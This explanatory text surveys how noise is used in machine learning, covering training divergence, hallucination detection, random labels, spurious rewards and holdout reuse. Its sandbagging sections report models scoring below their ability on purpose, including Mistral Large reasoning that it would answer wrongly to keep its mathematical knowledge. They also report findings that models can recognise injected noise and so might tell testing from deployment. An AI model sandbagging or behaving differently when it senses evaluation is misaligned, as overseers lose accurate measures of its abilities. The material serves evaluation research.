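In those experiments, training still succeeded after the disturbance, but noise in the data can make it fail. Text from the web contains strings that no model could predict, such as the long codes that identify files. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text and pretrained models with about 0.5 to 5.2 billion weights. They ran every setting 20 times with different random seeds.

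A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps in a row. No run on clean text diverged. When the text contained noise, chance played a large part in whether a run diverged. Of four example runs with the same 1.3-billion-weight model and 15% noise, two diverged and two didn't.

The kind of noise mattered as much as the amount. With 55% noise, models diverged more often when the random tokens came from a list of five than when they came from all 200,000 in the vocabulary. Five-token noise is much easier to predict, so unpredictability can't explain the difference. A perfect model would have an average loss of 1.6 on each token of five-token noise, compared with 12.2 for noise from the full vocabulary. Whether the five tokens were common or rare in ordinary text made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues note that a 2025 study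 by Ru and colleagues, which drew its noise from the whole vocabulary, had found only a modest effect on the loss.

Deeper models were more fragile, while width had little effect. A 35-layer model diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) with only 5% noise, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%.

An engineer whose training run diverges needs to know whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found that these two kinds of divergence differ in their attention logits, the raw scores that determine how much each token draws on the others. When the learning rate was too high, runs diverged only in settings where the largest logit had passed about 4,000 by step 1,000. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800. The weights also grew with the learning rate but not with the share of noise.

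These thresholds may not apply to other designs. The models did not normalise the quantities used to compute the attention logits, a common technique that would probably change the thresholds and might prevent some of the failures. Each run also covered only about 5 billion tokens, too few to show how often such noise would disrupt a full pretraining run.

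## Can noise expose wrong answers and concealed abilities?

The tests described so far mostly compare a model's answers with an answer key, but people usually ask a model questions because they don't have the answers. Without a key, a program can still ask the model the same question several times, with fresh noise each time, and count how often the answer changes. Frequent changes suggest that the answer is unreliable.

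The formula for a flat boundary also applies here if the distance to the boundary is replaced by the lead of the model's answer over its rival. If the lead is half the standard deviation of the noise's effect on it, the answer flips in 31% of runs. If the lead is three standard deviations, it flips in 0.13%. Ten noisy runs are usually enough to distinguish these two cases. But the flip rate measures only the size of the lead, so the method works only if wrong answers tend to have smaller leads than right ones.

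### Leaving dropout on

Engineers normally switch dropout off when training ends. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on and ran the network many times on each input. They used the average output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

Their justification comes from Bayesian statistics. Many different settings of the weights fit a training set about equally well, and where their predictions differ, the data don't determine the answer. Comparing all these settings would take far too much computation. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximates the comparison for one kind of statistical model, so each run with randomly chosen units switched off represents one plausible network.

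In one experiment, they trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for predictions far beyond the data. With dropout off, a network gave a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, the average prediction was just as senseless, but the outputs were widely spread. In another experiment, they gave a digit-recognition network 12 images of a "1", each rotated further than the last. It labelled the first five "1", the next two "5" and the last five "7". For the two images labelled "5", the outputs varied enormously across 100 runs, which would be a good reason to have a person check them.

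However, the spread depends on the model's design and training settings as well as on missing data. In the Mauna Loa experiment, it kept growing with distance from the data in networks with the ReLU activation function, but levelled off in networks with an activation function that flattens at its ends. In the straight-line example, training with a dropout rate of 0.1 gave a slope of 1.8. If dropout stays on after training, the outputs at x = 1 have a standard deviation of 1.8 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.6, whether the engineer trained the model on a hundred examples or a million.

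### Noise inside language models

Most recent language models train without dropout, and switching it on afterwards can damage them. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) tested this on a set of common-sense questions. Dropping 1% of the signals in some upper layers cut accuracy from 70.1% to 67.5%, while adding small random numbers to the signals gave an accuracy of 70.8%.

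Liu and colleagues used added noise to look for hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. The usual method relies on the randomness that language models already have. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so repeated answers can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Liu and colleagues kept this randomness and also added noise to the internal signals in roughly the top third of the layers. They added a random number between 0 and α to each value, with α at most 0.11.

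The program draws one list of random numbers per answer and uses it for every token and every chosen layer, so the same slightly altered model generates the whole answer. Drawing new noise for each layer worked less well, perhaps because the noise partly cancels out.

After ten answers, the program measures their disagreement with the entropy

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of answers that gave result j. If all ten agree, H is zero. In an example with three answers, two runs correctly worked out that a robe needs 3 bolts of fibre and one said 4, which gives an entropy of 0.28 with base-10 logarithms.

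The table shows how well the entropy separated questions the model got wrong from those it got right. A score of 50 is no better than guessing. A score of 80 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 80% of the time, counting ties as half. The first number in each cell is for ordinary repeated sampling, and the second is for sampling with internal noise added.

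| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common sense (CSQA) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51.4 → 57.1 | 59.0 → 61.7 | 68.7 → 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.5 → 82.7 | 70.7 → 72.8 | 77.4 → 78.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.9 → 72.5 | 75.1 → 76.6 | 82.0 → 82.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 → 78.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 | 75.9 → 77.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.6 → 76.1 | 70.6 → 71.6 | 74.0 → 75.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.2 → 79.3 | 67.6 → 69.1 | 73.4 → 75.1 |

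The average gain was 4.6 points on mathematics, 2.0 on common sense and 1.1 on trivia. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise helps more when a model reasons in several steps, because the effects of the noise accumulate. On the mathematics problems, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 brought further improvement, but raising the temperature to 1.0 did not.

These gains are real but modest, and they come partly from tuning. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model and dataset, using questions with known answers. When they used one setting for all three datasets, Llama 3.2's gain on mathematics fell from 6.2 points to 3.4. The choice of disagreement measure can also matter more than the noise. On trivia questions, they tried five other measures with Llama 2 7B, and noise improved each by 0.5 to 1.7 points. But the best of the five scored 79.3 without noise, higher than any of the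 other four scored with noise. The models are also small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

### Errors that never waver

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, checking its answers for disagreement won't reveal the error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's single most likely answer was wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

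Tan and colleagues then tested a detector based on the entropy of the answers' meanings. On the scale used above, it scored between 82 and 92 for inconsistent errors and between 36 and 54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores are expected almost by definition, since an error repeated across 15 draws has the same low entropy as a confident correct answer.

Their experiments used ordinary sampling, without noise on the internal signals. Adding such noise might change some of these wrong answers, and in Liu and colleagues' mathematics test it reduced the overlap between the entropies of right and wrong answers. But it can't change a wrong answer whose lead over the alternatives is much larger than the noise.

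A second model can help more. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a small network to recognise errors from a model's internal signals. For self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the network scored 79, or 87 when it could also use the signals of a second model reading the same answer. This method needs answers already marked right or wrong.

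A model can make steady errors on questions it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then added a short introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the model's wrong answers. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, from 9% to 43%.

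A program that only repeats the prompt with the introduction would not detect these errors, but asking the same question without the introduction would produce a conflicting answer. Rewording can therefore expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. A consistent answer is evidence of reliability only against the kinds of disturbance the program has tried.

### Models that score below their ability

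Developers and governments test new models for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. The tests can mislead them if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately scores below its true ability. A model might sandbag because its developer prompted or trained it to, or because something in the test gives it a reason to.

Adding noise to a model's weights normally lowers its test scores. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, predicted that it would sometimes raise the score of a sandbagging model. The hidden ability should show if the noise disrupts whatever makes the model underperform before it does much damage to the ability itself.

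They added Gaussian noise to the weights at levels from σ = 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with five random seeds. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent. For each model and test, they calculated

improvement ratio = (best score at any noise level) / (score without noise).

The ratio can't be below 1, because σ = 0 is one of the levels.

The researchers made models underperform in three ways. Some models received a prompt telling them to get most answers wrong. Others were "password-locked", meaning they had been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The third method gave Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, a reason to do badly. It was told to perform as well as possible, but it read in a file during the test that the developers would erase its mathematical knowledge if it scored above 5% in arithmetic.

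The table shows some of the results. WMDP is a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science (ARC) | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | Prompt | 1.03 | 1.56 |
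| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Warning in a file | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The underperforming version had the higher ratio in every pair they tested. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise sandbagging from the ratio alone. On models left out of its training, the classifier was right 96.2% of the time with five noise seeds and 84.6% with one.

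The method worked least well on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-small, where the classifier's accuracy was 90%. In only 61% of cases, a single seed gave the underperforming Llama 3 8B a higher ratio than the normal version reached with any seed. An auditor would also have no normal version for comparison. Llama 3 8B reached a ratio of 1.14 on GSM8K while performing normally, only slightly below the 1.18 it reached on WMDP while underperforming.

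### How much ability did the noise reveal?

The largest ratio in the table overstates the effect. No score can exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means that Phi-3-medium started below 10%. Most of these science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. If a model scores 7% because it avoids the right answers, noise that turns its answers into guesses raises the score to 25%. That is a ratio of 3.6, but it doesn't show that the model can do the task. The auditor hardly needs noise in such a case, because a score far below guessing already shows that the model can recognise the right answers.

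Guessing can't explain the results on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number. Mistral Large solved two thirds of 30 problems without noise, and two noisy copies solved all 30. Choosing the best of about 500 noisy copies inflates any score, but not by this much. If every copy had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem independently, the best of 500 would typically solve 27, and only about one in 400 sets of 500 copies would include a perfect score.

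The model's written reasoning supports Tice and colleagues' explanation. Without noise, Mistral Large often wrote that it would answer incorrectly to stay below the threshold, while the two noised copies with perfect scores never mentioned the warning. But anyone reading the original model's reasoning could have caught it without adding noise. Deleting one short phrase about monitoring from the instructions was also enough to restore full performance. A model that hides its ability without writing down why would be harder to catch, and the password-locked models are the study's closest example.

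A small replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, used a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its author prompted the model to underperform on 350 GSM8K problems and tried five noise levels with each of ten random seeds. The score rose for only some seeds. With some seeds, a little noise lowered the score, but a larger amount of the same noise raised it.

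In the replication, the model underperformed mostly by skipping its step-by-step working and guessing a number, and its accuracy closely followed how often it did this. When noise raised the score, the model had largely gone back to working through the problems. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting one crude strategy. A model that reasons normally but inserts a single deliberate mistake could be harder to expose, and the author found a few answers that may have been of this kind.

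### Gains in models that hide nothing

Later work made the signal look less reliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a version of the test at the UK AI Security Institute on models trained to underperform under certain conditions. Noise sometimes raised their scores, but it also raised scores when models were not underperforming. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks with underperformance and 1.038 on tasks without it, and the difference was not consistent across tasks. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the method can't distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary failure to bring out a model's full ability.

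This fits the experiments with RandOpt, in which many noisy copies of ordinary pretrained models beat the originals, partly because they wrote their answers in a format that the checker accepted. A rise in score too large to be chance shows that the original score understated what the model could do on that test. This is useful to an auditor whatever the cause, but it isn't evidence that the model underperformed on purpose. If the score doesn't rise, the auditor learns little, because the ability may be missing or the noise may have failed to reveal it.

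### Can a model tell that someone is adding noise?

All these tests are based on the assumption that noise disturbs the model's calculations but carries no information the model could act on. In April 2026, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, published evidence against this assumption in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*.

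They tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion weights. In the simplest experiment, the prompt contained two sentences, and a program applied dropout or Gaussian noise to the model's internal signals for one of them. The model then had to identify the disturbed sentence. Every model was at least about 80% accurate once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether the models would pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question. They asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer only about half the time, yet the models answered at least 95% of these questions correctly over a range of disturbance strengths. They ran the later experiments within that range.

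The task was harder when models were given only one sentence and a yes-or-no question. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, five of the eight models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and Gaussian noise at least 95.9% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did worse. Disturbed models rarely said yes when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so the disturbance wasn't just making them answer yes.

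Naming the disturbance was even harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, got better at naming both dropout and noise as the strength increased. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout", and even at the highest strength it correctly answered "noise" only 14.5% of the time. With the labels "masking" and "jitter" instead, it identified the noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. According to their technical reports, the models weren't trained with either disturbance, so it's unclear how they connect the words with the effect.

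Fornasiere and colleagues worry mainly about dropout. Some developers still train large models with it but switch it off afterwards, so a model that can detect dropout has a clue about whether it is in training. It could then behave well in training and differently in use, even if nothing in the prompt showed which was which.

The same problem could affect a noise test for sandbagging. If a model treats noise as a sign that it is being tested, its score may change for that reason, not because the noise disrupted anything. An underperforming model might then hide its ability more carefully, and a low score under noise would be falsely reassuring.

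So far this is only a possibility. The models answered direct questions about the disturbance, and the experiments don't show that they would act on it unprompted. The program also disturbed only one sentence of the prompt, whereas weight noise affects everything the model processes, so the model has nothing clean to compare against. An auditor could find the weakest noise that a model reports and check whether the score also rises under weaker noise. Such a rise would be harder to explain as a reaction to the test.

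## How can noise guard an evaluation against false conclusions?

Researchers can use noise to test an explanation by replacing the supposed cause of a result with random numbers and repeating the experiment. If the result stays the same, the supposed cause wasn't needed. Two well-known experiments did this with the labels and the rewards that models learn from. Adding noise to test scores also helps when researchers consult the same test set many times.

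### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training image a random label, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled a truck. Each image kept its random label throughout training. The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks trained without dropout, weight decay or altered copies of the images.

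| Network and images | Training set, true labels | Test set, true labels | Training set, random labels | Test set, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Plain three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.5 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

With random labels, the networks could learn nothing about dogs or trucks, and their test accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Their training accuracy hardly changed, so high training accuracy is very weak evidence that a network has learned anything useful.

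The networks also reached zero training error when Gaussian noise replaced the photographs. They fitted these images faster than photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of similar things do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network can therefore both learn a real pattern and memorise its exceptions.

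Regularisation didn't prevent memorisation. Inception v3 still fitted 91.2% of the random labels on ImageNet when trained with dropout and weight decay. On the true labels, regularisation raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%, but even without it, accuracy was far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

### What the random labels ruled out

Statistical theory had offered an explanation for why trained models work on new data: a model that can fit only a few patterns is unlikely to fit the training set by luck. One measure of this flexibility, Rademacher complexity, takes random labels sᵢ of +1 or −1 and asks how well the best available function h matches them:

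average over random labels of the largest value of (1/N) Σ sᵢh(xᵢ).

A value near 0 means the functions can't fit random labels, and 1 means they can fit them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues' networks would score close to 1, where the theory's limit on the gap between training and test error is too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2N + n weights can fit any labels on N examples with n inputs each. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped as in their experiments, that is about 102,000 weights, and their smallest network had 1.2 million.

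The experiment shows what these networks can do, but they may behave differently with true labels. For example, AlexNet with weight decay learned the true CIFAR-10 labels but failed to fit the random ones.

Fitting the training data exactly isn't necessarily harmful. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST digits exactly with a linear method that picks the smallest weights that fit, and it misclassified only 1.2% of test digits. Small weights can't fully explain the low error, because preparing the images differently halved it while increasing the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

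*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images, which can help when they later train on new images with true labels. Training on random labels first can also hurt, because the network's later layers become too specialised. Why deep networks generalise is still under discussion. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes the random-label result as evidence against the idea that they generalise because they effectively choose from a simple set of functions.

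### Rewards from a coin toss

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with weaker or meaningless rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

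| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss contains no information about mathematics. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so a coin toss favours and penalises every answer equally often. Yet training with coin-toss rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced.

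The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models gained little from meaningless rewards or got worse. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training data, every reward except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

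### Habits the model already had

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before the extra training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

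The increased use of code explains only part of the gain. If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for answers without it, the rise in code use to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, half the gain from coin-toss rewards. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, training on wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

Some of the improvement may also come from a low starting score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which is easy to do.

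### A bias in the algorithm

In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say that rewards assigned by coin toss can strengthen a model's habit because of clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In a typical setting, rewards stop pushing the probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and penalties stop pushing it down once it falls to 0.8 times that value.

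If a token's probability starts at 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6 only penalties still act, and below 0.4 only rewards do, so random rewards push the probability back toward that range from either side. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push the probability up. The model then becomes more likely to do what it already usually did.

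Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found evidence of such a bias. With random rewards, GRPO could raise or lower performance considerably, while two other training algorithms left it flat. In a simple choice problem without language, GRPO also favoured options that were already likely.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping causes the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and scores often rose without it. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, though their results varied greatly between runs.

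Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages zero. Its total therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the total from a steady bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. A bias one seventeenth as large would match the ordinary part's total after about 300 steps, which is how long Shao and colleagues trained, but the true bias could be much smaller.

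### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had been trained on the problems in the MATH-500 test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem word for word.

They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long chains of fractions and powers. Training on correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its results. This fits the idea that random rewards help a model retrieve answers it has memorised. But long arithmetic is also a different kind of task from MATH-500, and Qwen was less sure of its answers there, so the experiment doesn't fully separate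 memory from skill.

Follow-up studies disagree about the role of contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the internal signals of a Qwen model trained on meaningless rewards and concluded that the training activates memorised answers. It found no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the deciding factor is existing skill at the task, and that contamination isn't necessary.

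Chen and colleagues also favour skill as the explanation. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a stronger Llama model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable and the score collapsed. A smaller Qwen-Math model gained less, even though it may also have been exposed to the test, so contamination alone is probably not enough. Contamination may still be necessary, because the Llama model's base and teacher had both been exposed to MATH-500 too. The paper's mathematical model can explain why strong models fluctuate less but not why they improve, because in it random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average at any level of skill.

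*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations could also each be partly true. A bias in the algorithm could strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, and on MATH-500 that may include both writing code and recalling answers.

Whichever explanation is right, a new training method that adds 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score has done no better than random rewards. Shao and colleagues recommend including random rewards as a comparison and testing several families of models. When they tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers, both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a different precaution, removing overlaps between the reinforcement learning data and the model's earlier training data.

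### Wearing out a test set

Even a test set that no model was trained on can give false results if researchers use it repeatedly. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) cites a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the usual 5% significance threshold. With 20 harmless colours, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

An analyst who plans 20 tests in advance can correct for the number of tests, but the correction is much harder when each test depends on the results of the previous one, as happens when an engineer keeps adjusting a model to raise its test score.

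In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) ran a simulation on pure noise. They used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (test data kept out of training). Each example had 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

A simulated analyst kept the features that seemed linked to the label in the same direction, by at least one standard deviation, in both the training set and the holdout. About 500 features passed by chance. The analyst then let 500 selected features vote on each label. This classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but 50% on fresh data.

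In the holdout, each selected feature leans towards the right label by only about 0.015 of its standard deviation. Over 500 features, the lean adds up to 7.6, while the random variation in their sum has a standard deviation of only √500, or 22.4. The vote is therefore right with probability Φ(7.6/22.4), or 63%, which accounts for the 13 points above the 50% expected by chance.

### Answering with noise

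Dwork and colleagues' remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can see the training data freely but can only ask the program for averages, such as a model's accuracy. The program has a threshold T and a budget B, and handles each question as follows:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It adds random noise to T and checks whether the two averages differ by more than this noisy threshold.
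3. If they don't, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knows.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose T is 0.04 and a model scores 80% on the training set. If it scores 79% on the holdout, the program will usually return 80%. If it scores 70%, the program returns 70% plus a little noise, and the analyst learns that the model has overfitted.

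The guarantee comes from differential privacy, the same idea that led to randomised smoothing. The noise keeps the analyst from learning enough about the holdout's accidental patterns to exploit them. The protection weakens gradually as the program reveals more answers, so the program needs a budget.

In the simulation, the holdout and training averages for a single feature typically differed by about 0.014, well below T. The program therefore nearly always returned the training value, so the analyst could no longer select features that fitted the holdout by luck. The final classifier showed almost no overfitting to the holdout. In a second simulation, 20 of the features had a weak but real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

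### How many questions can it answer?

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The number that do can grow almost as fast as the square of the holdout's size. *The Generic Holdout* compares this with ordinary reuse, in which the number of safe questions grows only in proportion to the size of the data. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can accurately answer many more questions than the square of the data's size if an adversary chooses them.

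These growth rates omit very large constants. Suppose an engineer wants 1,000 answers, all correct to within 10 percentage points with 95% probability, and sets a budget of ten. Putting these numbers into the published theorem gives a holdout of about 17 million examples, while the MATH-500 benchmark has only 500 questions. The simulation used 10,000 examples, with a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so it had no formal guarantee.

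### Do current benchmarks use it?

It is unclear whether any major AI benchmark uses Thresholdout today. Thresholdout can't protect a benchmark whose questions and answers are public, such as MATH-500, because anyone can calculate the exact score. The people running the benchmark would need to keep the answers private and do all the scoring themselves.

The Ladder, a related method designed for competition leaderboards, limits feedback without adding noise. According to *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), the leaderboard releases a new score only when a submission improves significantly on earlier ones. The paper proposes a similar restriction for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and check each change on the same benchmark. A program tells the agent only whether the change was accepted, and limits the total risk of error across all possible sequences of decisions.

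Withholding the exact score isn't enough without such a limit. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) proves that an automated search can inflate its final score even if its only feedback is which of two programs did better, provided the programs can recognise individual test items. However, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* cites several studies in which reused benchmarks showed less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts. This may be one reason benchmark organisers have felt little pressure to add noise.

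Adding noise to the scores also protects only against overfitting that occurs when researchers use those scores to make choices. If the test questions are already in a model's training data, as Wu and colleagues found for Qwen and MATH-500, the model can do well on the holdout even if no one has used it before, and Thresholdout would report the high score as genuine.
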